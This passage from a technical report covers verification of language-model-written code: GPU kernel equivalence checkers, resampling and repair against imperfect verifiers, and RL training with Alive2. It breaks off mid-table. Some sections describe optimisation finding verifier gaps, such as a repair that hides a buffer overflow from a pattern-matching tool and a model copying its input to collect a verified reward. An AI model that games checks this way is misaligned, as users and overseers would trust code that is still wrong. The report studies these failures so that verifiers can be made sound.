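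### Why one schedule is enough

Volta tries only one of the many orders in which the hardware can execute the threads' statements. After the barrier in the softmax example, each thread sets the sum to zero, adds four numbers and stores the result, which makes six statements once the loop is unrolled. Four threads can interleave these statements in about 2.3 trillion ways.

The argument that one order can stand for all of them relies on *confluence*. Confluence means that if a program can reach state A under one schedule and state B under another, then some state C can be reached from both A and B. A finished program can't take further steps, so two finished runs must have ended in the same state.

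Confluence holds because neighbouring steps from different threads can be swapped. If thread 0 writes `buf[0]` and thread 1 then writes `buf[1]`, the opposite order has the same effect. The only steps that can't be swapped are conflicting accesses to the same location with no barrier between them, which Volta reports as races. A series of swaps therefore turns any schedule of a race-free program into any other. The full proof, which the researchers checked in Agda, a proof assistant similar to Lean, also has to show that steps can be swapped with barriers.

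So if Volta's single run finishes without a race, every other schedule finishes with the same output formulas. If threads deadlock in that run, the kernel can deadlock on real hardware too. Volta's race reports are never false alarms, because the conflicting accesses in each report can happen one right after the other in either order.

### What Volta can and cannot check

These results apply only to kernels whose thread count and array sizes are known in advance, and whose branches and memory addresses depend only on the thread's number and those sizes, not on the data. Each thread then executes a fixed list of instructions. This restriction makes an exact method possible, even though equivalence is undecidable for programs in general. Within this class, the method is also *complete*, meaning that if two output formulas differ, the kernels give different results for some input. The completeness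 proof covers addition, multiplication and simple exponentials. Volta also handles maxima, but with simplification rules that the proof doesn't cover.

Many kernels for machine learning fit the class because developers tune them for fixed sizes. Sorting kernels don't, since they branch on the data. Volta also doesn't support square roots, which normalisation layers need. If it reaches code it can't handle, it stops with an error and the kernel goes unverified. A successful proof covers all input values but only one set of sizes, so the softmax proof for N = 4 doesn't apply to N = 5.

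Volta finished every comparison in under three minutes.

| Optimised kernels | Written by | Result | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 parallel sums | People | Equivalent | 0.003 s |
| 3 parallel sums | People | Data race | 0.001 s |
| 6 matrix multiplications | People | Equivalent | 121–129 s |
| 3 FlashAttention kernels | People | Equivalent | 158–163 s |
| 3 matrix multiplications | A compiler | Equivalent | 4–79 s |
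| 1 convolution | A language model | Equivalent | 46 s |
| 3 matrix multiplications | Claude Code | Equivalent | 42–53 s |

The three sums with races are the versions in the NVIDIA tutorial that rely on the discontinued warp behaviour. Volta also found five known races in the molecular simulation library OpenMM and in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training language models. It proved the developers' fixed versions of these kernels free of races.

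Driscoll and colleagues also found kernel code in which 64 threads read from a shared array of 48 elements. On the GPUs they tried, the out-of-bounds reads returned zeros and nothing crashed. NVIDIA's own memory checker can miss such reads, but Volta reports them as errors.

Only four of the kernels in the table came from language models, and all four were correct, so the experiment shows that Volta can handle such kernels but not how often it would catch a faulty one. The published comparisons cover only the first block of each kernel and assume that the others behave alike, although each human-written matrix multiplication uses 4,096 blocks. The convolution has 302,500 output positions, which its blocks process 128 at a time, so the last block handles only 36. Checking the first block would not reveal a mistake in the code for that partial block. A user who wants a guarantee for the whole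 kernel would have to check the other blocks too.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Volta treats the contents of arrays as real numbers. A GPU uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

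Over the real numbers both expressions equal 1, so Volta would accept a kernel that replaced one with the other.

The difference matters even in the softmax example. If x₀ = 100, then e^x₀ is larger than any single-precision number, so the reference kernel stores infinity, divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"). The FlashAttention version subtracts the maximum first and gives the right answer. Volta proves the two kernels equivalent although one of them fails on this input. A proof over the real numbers would also accept GPT-5.5's unstable variance formula.

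Driscoll and colleagues chose to compare kernels over the real numbers because a checker that required identical floating-point results would probably reject many heavily optimised kernels. Bounds on the worst possible rounding error don't help much either, since contrived inputs make them enormous. A proof over the reals still rules out logic errors that a test's tolerance might hide, such as leaving out a step that clips large values, but rounding errors have to be checked by testing.

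### Proofs about floating-point results

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) instead requires the kernel to produce the same single-precision result as the PyTorch program. A model writes a CUDA kernel, and fixed translators convert both the kernel and the PyTorch program into Lean. An automatic solver then tries to prove them equal. If it fails, a separate agent running the same model can continue the proof.

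Exponentials are hard to verify because the floating-point standard doesn't say exactly how to round them. The system uses the same symbol, with no known properties, for the exponential in both the kernel and the reference. A sigmoid kernel that computes 1/(1 + e^(−x)) passes because it applies the symbol to the same argument as the reference and then performs the same operations. The mathematically equal e^x/(1 + e^x) would be rejected, correctly, because it gives NaN for x = 100. In one case GPT-5.6 Terra used `__expf`, a faster and less accurate exponential. The translator gave it a different symbol, so the proof failed, and the model went back to the standard function.

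The Lean proof covers a sequential version of the kernel, which is a valid substitute for the parallel one only if the threads don't race. A separate tool, VerCors, has to prove that they don't, and that the kernel is memory safe. It uses annotations that the model adds to the kernel, which state the size of each array and which locations each thread may read or write.

Browne and colleagues tried two models on 30 KernelBench problems, with up to five attempts at each.

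| Model | Same results (Lean) | Safe (VerCors) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Some rejections concern inputs few testers would think of. Floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which the PyTorch ReLU turns into positive zero. Opus 5 wrote a version that replaces a number with zero only if it is less than zero. Negative zero is not less than zero, so it came out unchanged, and the proof failed until the model corrected the code. GPT-5.6 Terra never got its softmax accepted because it used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference passes NaN on.

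Other rejections were false alarms. One of Opus 5's matrix multiplications was safe, but VerCors rejected it because the annotations left out the array sizes. The model added the sizes without changing the code that does the calculation.

Requiring identical results also rules out many optimisations that make kernels fast, though Browne and colleagues weren't aiming for speed. For a matrix multiplication, the order of the additions is part of the specification, so a kernel that splits the sum among several threads would generally fail.

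The guarantee also depends on the translators, the solver, and the assumption that PyTorch and the GPU compute the same exponential. As with contracts for C, somebody has to check that the preconditions in the annotations aren't too strict. The prompt includes an instruction to write the weakest reasonable preconditions, but the system can't enforce this.

### LARK: proofs in segments

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) returns to exact arithmetic, but language models write the proofs and Lean checks nearly the whole argument. The system compares a kernel with a PyTorch program, so unlike Volta, it doesn't need a trustworthy reference kernel.

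The main example is a model-written matrix multiplication of about 300 lines of PTX. In each of 16 steps, the threads copy a slice of each matrix into shared memory, multiply the slices, and add the products to a running total. The threads must wait at a barrier before the next copy, or a fast thread could overwrite a slice that another thread is still reading. The faulty version omits this barrier but can still pass every test on a particular GPU.

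A fixed translator turns the kernel into a Lean description that follows it instruction by instruction. The proof then has three stages:

- **No races.** For every stretch of code between barriers, Lean checks that no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes. The version with the missing barrier fails here, and the failed proof identifies two threads that use the same location.
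- **Segmentation.** A model groups the instructions into segments and turns repeated ones into loops. Lean must then prove that the segmented program does exactly what the original does, so a bad grouping can't lead to a false proof.
- **Equivalence.** A model proves that the segments together compute what the PyTorch program specifies. For the matrix multiplication, a natural invariant is that after k steps the running total equals the product of the first k pairs of slices. The model proves that each step preserves the invariant, and after step 16 the total is the full product.

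Segmentation saves work because the model can prove a loop body once. On a FlashAttention kernel, a proof without segmentation used 29% more input tokens than a segmented proof, even counting the tokens used to create and verify the segments.

People still have to check the Lean model of the GPU and its instructions, which the researchers compared with real hardware on random inputs. They also have to check the Lean version of each PyTorch program, which a language model wrote, and the description of where inputs and outputs are in memory. None of this depends on the particular kernel, so one review can cover every kernel written for the same task. To conclude that a kernel without races gives the same result when its threads run one after another, the researchers rely on a known theorem that they did not prove in Lean.

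LARK's model also treats integers as exact, so a proof doesn't rule out overflow. Memory in the model has no upper limit, so a kernel could write past the end of its output array and still get a certificate, provided the output is right. LARK therefore doesn't guarantee memory safety, which most of the other verifiers in this report check first, and a user would need another tool for that.

LARK's evaluation used KernelCraft, a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks. On 12 single-operation tasks, GLM 5.3 completed proofs for 10 kernels in PTX, 10 in HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA) and 9 in CUDA. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna managed three in each language. On five harder tasks that combine several operations, Claude Opus 5.5 completed proofs for all five and GLM 5.3 for one. The failures were unfinished proofs, which don't show that the kernels were faulty. GLM 5.3's successful PTX proofs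 took an average of over 300 million input tokens each.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues also introduced single errors into verified kernels, such as a changed operator or a missing barrier, and LARK rejected all 42 faulty versions. Lean can't prove a false statement, so the experiment mainly tests whether the translator and the GPU model represent such errors faithfully.

Finally, the researchers took ten kernels from widely used open-source projects, including vLLM and SGLang, which run language models. They had to adapt the kernels before verifying them, and this slightly changed the meaning of nine, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. LARK verified nine of the ten, but the proofs apply to the adapted versions.

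The tenth kernel, a softmax from the llm.c project, contains a data race that the researchers describe as new. In its last pass, a thread reads a neighbouring output cell while another thread may be writing to it. The reading thread discards the value, so the race doesn't affect the output and comparing outputs can't reveal it. LARK still rejects the kernel, because its proof that threads can run one after another applies only to kernels without races.

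## What to do when the check fails: sampling again, repair and fallback

In the LARK experiment, GLM 5.3 failed to complete proofs for two of its 12 PTX kernels. Those kernels may well be correct, but a user who wants a guarantee can't run them. The user can have the model write a new program or use the verifier's report to repair the old one. If the rejection looks like a false alarm, a more precise analysis may accept the program unchanged. Failing that, the user can keep an older program they already trust, or do without the program. How risky these options are depends mostly on whether the verifier ever accepts an incorrect program.

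### Drawing again until the verifier accepts

Suppose a model writes many independent programs for one task. Let c be the share that are correct, meaning they have the property the verifier checks. Let r be the share of correct programs the verifier accepts, and e the share of wrong programs it accepts. A sound verifier has e = 0. False alarms and timeouts make r less than 1.

The verifier accepts a single draw with probability

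p = cr + (1 − c)e.

Here cr is the chance that the model writes a correct program and the verifier accepts it, and (1 − c)e is the chance that the model writes a wrong program and the verifier accepts it anyway. The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones is therefore

(1 − c)e / (cr + (1 − c)e).

An acceptance takes 1/p draws on average, and the chance of at least one acceptance within n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

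Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs, each correct with probability c = 0.2, and the verifier accepts a correct program with probability r = 0.6 and a wrong one with probability e = 0.001. About 2,000 programs are correct, and the verifier accepts about 1,200 of these and about 8 of the 8,000 wrong ones, so about 0.7% of the accepted programs are wrong. On average, the model must write about 8.3 programs to get one accepted, and the chance that at least one of the first ten is accepted is 72%.

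Now suppose the task is harder, and only one program in a thousand is correct. Of a million programs, 1,000 are correct, and the verifier accepts 600 of them. It also accepts 999 of the 999,000 wrong ones. About 62% of the accepted programs are now wrong, even though the verifier still rejects 99.9% of wrong programs.

| Correct (c) | Wrong but accepted (e) | Average draws | Success within ten draws | Wrong among accepted |
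|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 8.3 | 72% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 625 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 8.3 | 72% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1,667 | 0.6% | 0 |

When e = 0, the verifier accepts no wrong programs, however bad the model is. The hard task therefore takes more draws than before.

I chose these values only to illustrate the formulas.

 Nobody has measured e for most real verifiers, but the soundness bugs in the eBPF verifier show that it can exceed zero.

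The formulas also require the draws to vary. In greedy decoding, a model always picks the most likely next token. Lunghi and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Coder-14B this way and got identical output every time, so drawing again under that setting achieves nothing.

### Late acceptances and hard tasks

For a single task, c, r and e stay the same from draw to draw, so an acceptance on the hundredth draw is exactly as reliable as one on the first, though reaching it takes more computing time.

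Across many tasks, this is no longer true if e is above zero. Suppose half the tasks are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one. The verifier soon accepts a program for most of the easy tasks, so later acceptances come increasingly from the hard ones.

| Draw on which the acceptance comes | Share of these acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 3.1% |
| 20 | 8.6% |
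| 50 | 54% |

A limit on the number of draws therefore makes the results more reliable. If the system stops after ten draws, 2% of the programs it accepts are wrong. If it continues to 1,000, it finds an accepted program for nearly all the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones, but 28% of the accepted programs are wrong. A developer who counted only solved tasks would think the higher limit was much better. With a sound verifier, a higher limit requires more computation but doesn't make the accepted programs less reliable.

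Requiring two verifiers to agree can also help. If each has r = 0.6 and e = 0.001, and their mistakes are independent, both accept a correct program 36% of the time and a wrong one once in a million. On the hard task, the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones falls from 62% to about 0.3%, though getting an accepted program then takes nearly 2,800 draws on average. Real verifiers may share a solver or a mistaken model of the machine, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

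### Correct programs that the verifier never accepts

For some tasks r is zero, and more draws won't help. Volta, for example, doesn't support square roots, so it can't verify any normalisation kernel that uses them. If the verifier also has gaps, more draws can do harm, because every program it accepts for such a task is wrong.

A hundred rejections in a row suggest that p is below about 3%, but they don't show whether the model rarely writes a correct program or the verifier rarely accepts one. The simplest way to find out is to give the verifier a program known to be correct, as the VeCoGen paper did for each of its contracts.

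Even when r is above zero, it differs from one correct program to another. Suppose half of a model's correct programs use a simple loop and half use intricate pointer arithmetic, and the verifier accepts 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Nine out of ten accepted correct programs will then use a simple loop. This selection may be welcome, since simple code is easier to maintain, but it can also favour slow code. For example, a verifier that requires identical floating-point results rejects most kernels that split a sum among several threads.

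If the verifier checks only safety, selecting programs that pass can also favour those that do too little. For example, a packet filter that lets everything through without reading the packets has no memory accesses that could be unsafe.

### How repair differs from a fresh draw

Repair is meant to produce a correct program sooner than sampling again would. But each new version depends on the previous one and on the verifier's report, so the samples are no longer independent. A model that misinterprets the report may make the same mistake in every round. VeCoGen's repair rounds solved four more problems, but each round also produced ten new candidates, so some of the gain may have come from the extra samples rather than the reports.

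A sound verifier's guarantee covers repaired programs too. With an unsound tool, repair can steer the model towards the gaps. Suppose a bug-finder warns about this line, which copies a string into a buffer without checking that it fits:

```c
strcpy(buf, name);
```

The model might replace it with a loop:

```c
int i = 0;
while ((buf[i] = name[i]) != '\0')
    i++;
```

The loop has the same overflow, but a tool that searches for calls to `strcpy` no longer raises an alarm. A sound analyser would still reject the program, because it can't prove that `i` stays within the buffer.

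This can happen without any intent on the model's part, because the process changes the program until the warnings stop, and they stop whether the model fixes the error or hides it. A value of e measured on fresh programs therefore doesn't apply to repaired ones. If repair raised e from 0.001 to 0.1 in the easy example above, with c and r unchanged, the share of accepted programs that are wrong would rise from 0.7% to 40%.

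False alarms also do more harm during repair than when the system samples again. Sampling again only discards a correct program, but a model asked to repair that program may break it.

### How well models repair code

Published results on repair range from very good to very poor. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) report some of the better ones in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*. They had four models write C functions for simple tasks and checked the 356 programs with Infer, a bug-finder that can miss errors. Infer reported 44 problems, five of them false alarms. Each model then tried to repair all the flagged programs, with up to six attempts per program.

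The repairs removed 131 of 170 reports, or 77%, and the best two models each removed 39 of 44. The researchers inspected the 39 remaining reports and judged all but one to be false alarms. The original five false alarms could account for at most 20 of these across the four models. In the other cases, the model had presumably fixed the code, but Infer still flagged it.

The same models were poor at finding the problems themselves. When the researchers asked about each kind of problem without showing Infer's report, Llama 3 70B recognised only 5 of 25. It was one of the two models whose repairs removed 89% of the reports, so seeing the report clearly helped. But Dolcetti and colleagues judged these repairs by running Infer again, which doesn't prove that the program still does its job.

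The models also received 155 programs that had failed a test, crashed or not compiled, along with the failed tests. Success now meant passing all the tests, and the models repaired between 13% and 59% of the programs. In some failures, the model kept adding special cases for particular inputs without finding a general solution.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) reports much lower success rates. The study examined 86,726 programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that seven models had written for programming-contest problems and that had failed to compile or hit an error while running. Out-of-bounds accesses made up about half of the runtime errors in C and 60% of those in C++. In one Java example, a loop reads `dp[i-2]` even when i is 1.

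Part of the dataset includes up to two further attempts after feedback from testing. After this feedback, only 4.5% of the programs with an out-of-bounds access passed all their tests, while 28.1% ran without an error but gave wrong output, and 67.5% still failed to run or no longer compiled. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the errors into types and tended to label unexplained crashes as out-of-bounds accesses. Among programs with other types of runtime error, 3.6 to 9.9% passed all tests after feedback.

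The gap between 77% and 4.5% arises partly because Dolcetti and colleagues counted reports that disappeared, while Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that became fully correct. For example, feedback removed missing-import errors in about 80% of cases, but only 12.4% of the programs then passed all their tests.

By a looser standard, about a third of the programs with out-of-bounds accesses ran without an error after feedback. That is still far below 77%, but several other differences between the studies could explain the rest of the gap. Infer names the kind of problem and the line, while a C program that crashes may report only a segmentation fault. The results with bpfix on rejected eBPF programs likewise suggest that a precise report helps. The contest problems were also harder, and the models had fewer attempts. All the models in these two studies are well behind the best of late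 2026, which would probably do better on both measures.

*Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) describes a system that gives a model up to three rounds of repair, with messages from the compiler and CodeQL. On 5,000 C tasks, the share of CodeLlama 7B's programs with a CodeQL finding fell from 49% to 19%. But CodeQL also guided the repairs and helped select the final version, so the improvement may be smaller by an independent measure.

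### When models follow the report too closely

Lunghi and colleagues used separate measures of security. On three Python benchmarks, they compared an unguided baseline with six other strategies, five of which use Semgrep or Bandit. In one strategy, called Steering, Semgrep checks the program after every new line. If Semgrep raises an alarm, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

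Steering worked best with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on the benchmark whose tasks the analysers usually flag.

| DeepSeek's programs | Unguided | With Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 96.3% | 82.2% |
| Judged secure | 54.3% | 77.6% |
| Working and judged secure | 52.5% | 64.4% |
| Working and free of alarms | 10.0% | 57.1% |

The share of programs that worked and raised no alarms rose by 47 percentage points, but the share that worked and were secure rose by only 12. Across three models and four ways of using the analysers' reports, the first share rose significantly in all 12 comparisons on this benchmark, and the second in only two. Hidden flaws explain only part of the difference. Between 39 and 52% of the working programs that the analysers originally flagged were judged secure, so removing those alarms did not improve security.

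The improvement was also possible without the analyser. When DeepSeek criticised and revised its own code, 63.5% of its programs were working and secure, almost the same as with Steering. But this strategy used 18.3 times as many output tokens as the baseline, compared with 1.7 times for Steering.

On the benchmark where the analysers miss nearly all the insecure programs, the strategies that depend on alarms had almost no alarms to act on, and none brought a significant improvement.

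The third benchmark shows how a false alarm can break a program. Its tasks require a web server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, so that programs outside the server's container can reach it. Semgrep flags this address as a security risk. The prompt included an instruction to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but the models removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases. The share of DeepSeek's servers that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. Successful attacks also became less common, partly because the attacker couldn't reach the server.

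Models don't always remove the flagged behaviour. When Semgrep flagged web requests, which the task often called for, DeepSeek kept them in 53% of cases. Success also depended on the kind of fix. Replacing an unsafe XML parser takes a small local change, and Steering did more good than harm in these cases for two of the three models. Removing Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 `eval` cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

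A sound verifier would prevent the hidden flaws that violate the property it checks, but not the broken servers. It can also raise false alarms, and a model may respond to them by removing something the program needs. A repair system therefore has to rerun the functional tests after every change.

### Making the analysis more precise

When the program is correct but the verifier is too imprecise to prove it, it is better to improve the analysis. In the easy example, raising r from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the average number of draws from 8.3 to 5.5. A more precise analysis can also let the verifier accept correct programs for a task where r was zero. As long as the refined analysis is still sound, this carries none of the risks of repair.

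A more precise analysis can take much longer, so an analyser has to apply the extra precision selectively. Suppose a C program calls a function `clear(a, n)` twice, once with an array of 8 elements and n = 8, and once with 16 elements and n = 16. Both calls are safe. An analyser that merges them records that the array has 8 or 16 elements and that n lies in [8, 16]. This allows an 8-element array with n = 16, so the analyser raises a false alarm. Analysing the calls separately avoids the alarm, but doing this for every chain of calls in a large program can take far too long.

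In *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis*, Wei, Zhang and Urban (2025) let a language model make choices of this kind. Their analyser, LLMAAM, works on a small functional language, not on C. It stores values at abstract addresses and merges values that share an address. Whenever LLMAAM needs an address, it sends the model a description of the analysis's current state. The model returns the details that the address should include, such as recent calls. More detail keeps more values separate.

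A bad reply can make the analysis slow or imprecise, but it can't make it unsound, because merging two values adds possible behaviours and never removes a real one. A theorem that Matthew Might and Panagiotis Manolios published in 2009 covers every possible choice of addresses, provided they come from a finite set. Once the analysis has finished, one can always construct a mapping from real addresses to abstract ones that shows the analysis covers every real execution.

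There is little evidence that a model chooses well. Wei and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini three times on each of four tiny programs and used the number of abstract states as a rough measure of precision, where fewer is better. LLMAAM's best run beat the best fixed strategy for the program in one case, tied with it in two and lost to it in one. On the program where LLMAAM won, its three runs produced 133, 153 and 272 states, and the best fixed strategy produced 203. The model's inconsistency affected only the precision of the result.

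Wei and colleagues suggest other choices a model could make without becoming part of the trusted base. For example, it could propose which variables a relational domain should track together. A poor grouping may cause false alarms, but it can't hide a bug as a poor harness can.

### Keeping the original program

When a model rewrites an existing function, a compiler that can't verify the new version can keep the original and lose only the speedup. Suppose the original takes 3 milliseconds and an accepted rewrite takes 2. If the chance of getting an accepted rewrite within ten draws is 72%, the average running time is about 2.3 milliseconds. If the verifier is sound, the program never does anything that the original didn't allow, whichever version the compiler uses.

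Falling back to the original code works only if that code is acceptable. If a change is meant to remove a security hole, keeping the old code leaves the hole in place. New software has no original to fall back on, though people can sometimes write and verify a simple, slow version in advance.

Otherwise the safe policy is to deliver nothing, but some research systems still return a program. Sriram and colleagues' system returns the best-scoring of its four attempts, even if CodeQL still finds problems in it. When Steering reaches its limit on corrections, it switches the analyser off and lets the model finish the program. This is reasonable in an experiment that needs a result for every task, but a system that promises verified code can't do the same.

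Delivering no program has consequences too. A machine without its packet filter may accept traffic that the filter would have blocked, and a truck needs the module that controls its brake lights. The developers have to decide beforehand what the rest of the system will do if no program passes.

Developers may also let a person approve a rejected program. Suppose a sound verifier accepts programs for 720 of 1,000 tasks, and reviewers approve programs for the other 280 but miss an error in 5% of them. About 14 of the 1,000 delivered programs are then wrong, all among the 280 without a proof. The developers can rely on the guarantee for the 720 only if they record which programs the verifier accepted.

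## Training a model on the verdicts of a compiler-code verifier

Sampling again and repair both leave the model unchanged, so it does not get better at writing correct programs, however many the verifier rejects. Developers can also train the model on the verifier's verdicts so that more of its programs pass. In LLM-VeriOpt, Fang and colleagues did this with Alive2 and a 3-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The model learned to optimise LLVM IR almost as well as a hand-written compiler pass, but about one in 18 of its rewrites still changed what the function does.

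### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with a desired answer for each. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token of that answer more likely. This trains the model to imitate the desired answer and treats every other answer as wrong. If the desired answer doubles x by shifting it one bit to the left, fine-tuning makes a correct answer that multiplies x by 2 less likely.

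In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the answers with high scores more likely. The score, or *reward*, can come from another model's rating or from a program that checks the answer, such as a test suite or a verifier. When a program checks the answer, the reward doesn't depend on the wording, so either way of doubling x can earn the full reward.

LLM-VeriOpt uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer i with reward rᵢ gets an *advantage*

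Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a program, and the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the attempt and 0 if not. If it accepts two, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58.

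### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then 0, and the model's weights don't change. The weights also don't change if all eight pass, because every reward again equals the mean. The model learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures.

On hard tasks, few groups of eight attempts include a success. A model that succeeds 20% of the time fails all eight attempts in about 17% of groups. At a success rate of 1%, it fails all eight in 92% of groups, and at 0.1%, in over 99%. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of prompts gave no signal in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

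*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards groups of attempts at a prompt when all the results are identical, and keeps sampling until it has enough groups with mixed results. This keeps the training batches full, but the model learns nothing from the prompts it always fails. Zhang, Han and colleagues make extra attempts at those prompts, two at a time, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. The extra attempts help only if the model has a realistic chance of succeeding.

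In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried to train a small model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one branch. The graph had ten branches of ten nodes each. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, and neither did three methods meant to help with rare rewards. One of these methods gives credit to a reasoning step if attempts that continue from it succeed more often than before, but no attempt ever succeeded, so no step earned credit.

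Mixing in an equal number of easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, got training started, and a model trained on this mixture solved about 85% of the hard puzzles. When the easier puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then give up, which rarely works on the hard puzzles, which have ten.

Another remedy is to fine-tune the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. LLM-VeriOpt does this and also gives partial credit for wrong answers.

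### A copy of the input is always correct

LLM-VeriOpt trains a model to imitate LLVM's `instcombine` pass, which makes thousands of small simplifications, such as replacing "add 3, then add 4" with "add 7". Compiler engineers call this *peephole optimisation* because each change involves only a few neighbouring instructions. The model receives a whole unoptimised function and writes a new version, and Alive2 tries to prove that the new version refines the old one.

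Fang and colleagues first tried the base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with one worked example in the prompt. Alive2 verified its output for 73.2% of 4,386 test functions, but in 56.8% of all cases the model had copied the function it was given. A copy always refines the original, so a program that returned its input unchanged would score almost 100%.

That leaves 16.4% of outputs that were both verified and different from the input. Most of these were still useless, since only 1.2% of the functions became faster. `instcombine` changed every function in the test set, so copying the input was never the best answer.

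A reward based only on Alive2's verdict would therefore encourage the model to copy its input. The model already does this often, and a copy receives the full reward, while any real optimisation risks an error.

### A reward for correct and similar code

For most of the training, Fang and colleagues used the reward

r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b.

- t is 1 if the answer follows the required format, and 0 otherwise.
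- a is 1 if Alive2 proves the new function correct, and 0 otherwise.
- m is 1 if the new function is identical to the output of `instcombine`, and 0 otherwise.
- b, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two texts are. It is a BLEU score, a measure from machine translation that counts the short sequences of words two texts share.

Here are the rewards for three answers in the right format:

| Answer | a | m | b | Reward |
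|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but similar to `instcombine`'s output | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Correct, but different | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Exact match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Among correctly formatted answers, a verified one always gets at least 2 and a wrong one less than 2, so similarity can't make up for an error. The similarity score matters most when every attempt in a group is wrong. If four wrong answers have b = 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, their rewards are 1.9, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.3. GRPO then favours the first, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give the model no signal. The similarity score requires a known good answer for comparison, but unlike the step-by-step credit that failed on the graph puzzle, it doesn't require any attempt to succeed.

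Similarity is a crude guide, because changing one token can break a function while b stays close to 1. The reward can also discourage good code. If the three answers in the table formed one group, the correct but different one would get an advantage of about −0.41, because the exact match raises the average. A copy of the input with b = 0.5 would get a reward of 2.5, slightly more than that correct optimisation.

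### Four models in sequence

Fang and colleagues trained four models, using the results of each stage in the next.

**Model Zero** is the base model trained using GRPO with this reward and a plain prompt. Most of its attempts to change the code failed, which gave it little to learn from, so it isn't a good optimiser. The researchers used it to collect mistakes, saving the failed attempts from its training with Alive2's explanation of each failure.

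**The Warm-up Model** is the base model after supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of example. One has a correct first answer, followed by a message that the check passed. The other has a failed attempt, Alive2's error message, and then the correct function from `instcombine`, which shows the model its own typical mistakes and how to correct them. In one published example, the failed attempt defines the register `storemerge` twice, which IR doesn't allow, and Alive2's message identifies the duplicate.

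**Model-Correctness** continues from the Warm-up Model with GRPO. It writes a first attempt, predicts Alive2's verdict on it, and then gives a final answer. The final answer earns the reward r. The first attempt and the prediction earn up to one more point:

- 1 if the attempt is correct and the model predicts that it will pass;
- between 0.5 and 1 if the attempt is wrong and the model predicts a failure, depending on how closely its error message resembles Alive2's;
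- 0 if the prediction is wrong.

A wrong first attempt can in theory receive as much reward as a correct one, but only if the model predicts Alive2's message exactly. Writing correct code is easier in practice, so the model gradually learned to do that. Alive2 itself checked every attempt during this training, whatever the model predicted.

**Model-Latency** starts from Model-Correctness and is trained further with a reward for speed. It uses the plain prompt again and writes only the final function, without predicting a verdict.

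### The reward for speed

The speed-up u is the estimated running time of the original function divided by that of the new one. The reward is zero if Alive2 doesn't prove the new function correct, or if u is 1 or less. Otherwise it is

min(1, (u − 1)/(U − 1))^γ.

U is the speed-up at which the reward reaches its maximum of 1. Fang and colleagues set it so that `instcombine` exceeds it on a fifth of the training functions. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which favours large improvements over small ones. With U = 3 and γ = 2, for example, the reward is 0.25 for a verified function that is twice as fast and 1 for one that is at least three times as fast. The reward for an unverified function is 0, even if it is ten times as fast.

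This reward no longer depends on similarity to `instcombine`, so the model can benefit from finding a better optimisation. A copy gets no reward, because u = 1, and neither does a wrong answer, so the model has no reason to prefer a safe copy to a risky rewrite. That is sensible if a verifier checks every output before use, since the compiler keeps the original function in both cases. Without that check, the reward would dangerously encourage the model to risk wrong code.

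Such a strict reward would have given little signal earlier in training, but by this stage about 88% of the model's outputs were verified and different from the input, so most groups contained some successes.

### Results on 4,386 functions

The test functions come from the LLVM and GCC test suites, which developers use to find compiler bugs. None of these functions appeared in the training data. Each model made one attempt per function, using greedy decoding.

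| Share of all functions | Base model | Model-Correctness | Model-Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by Alive2 | 73.2% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
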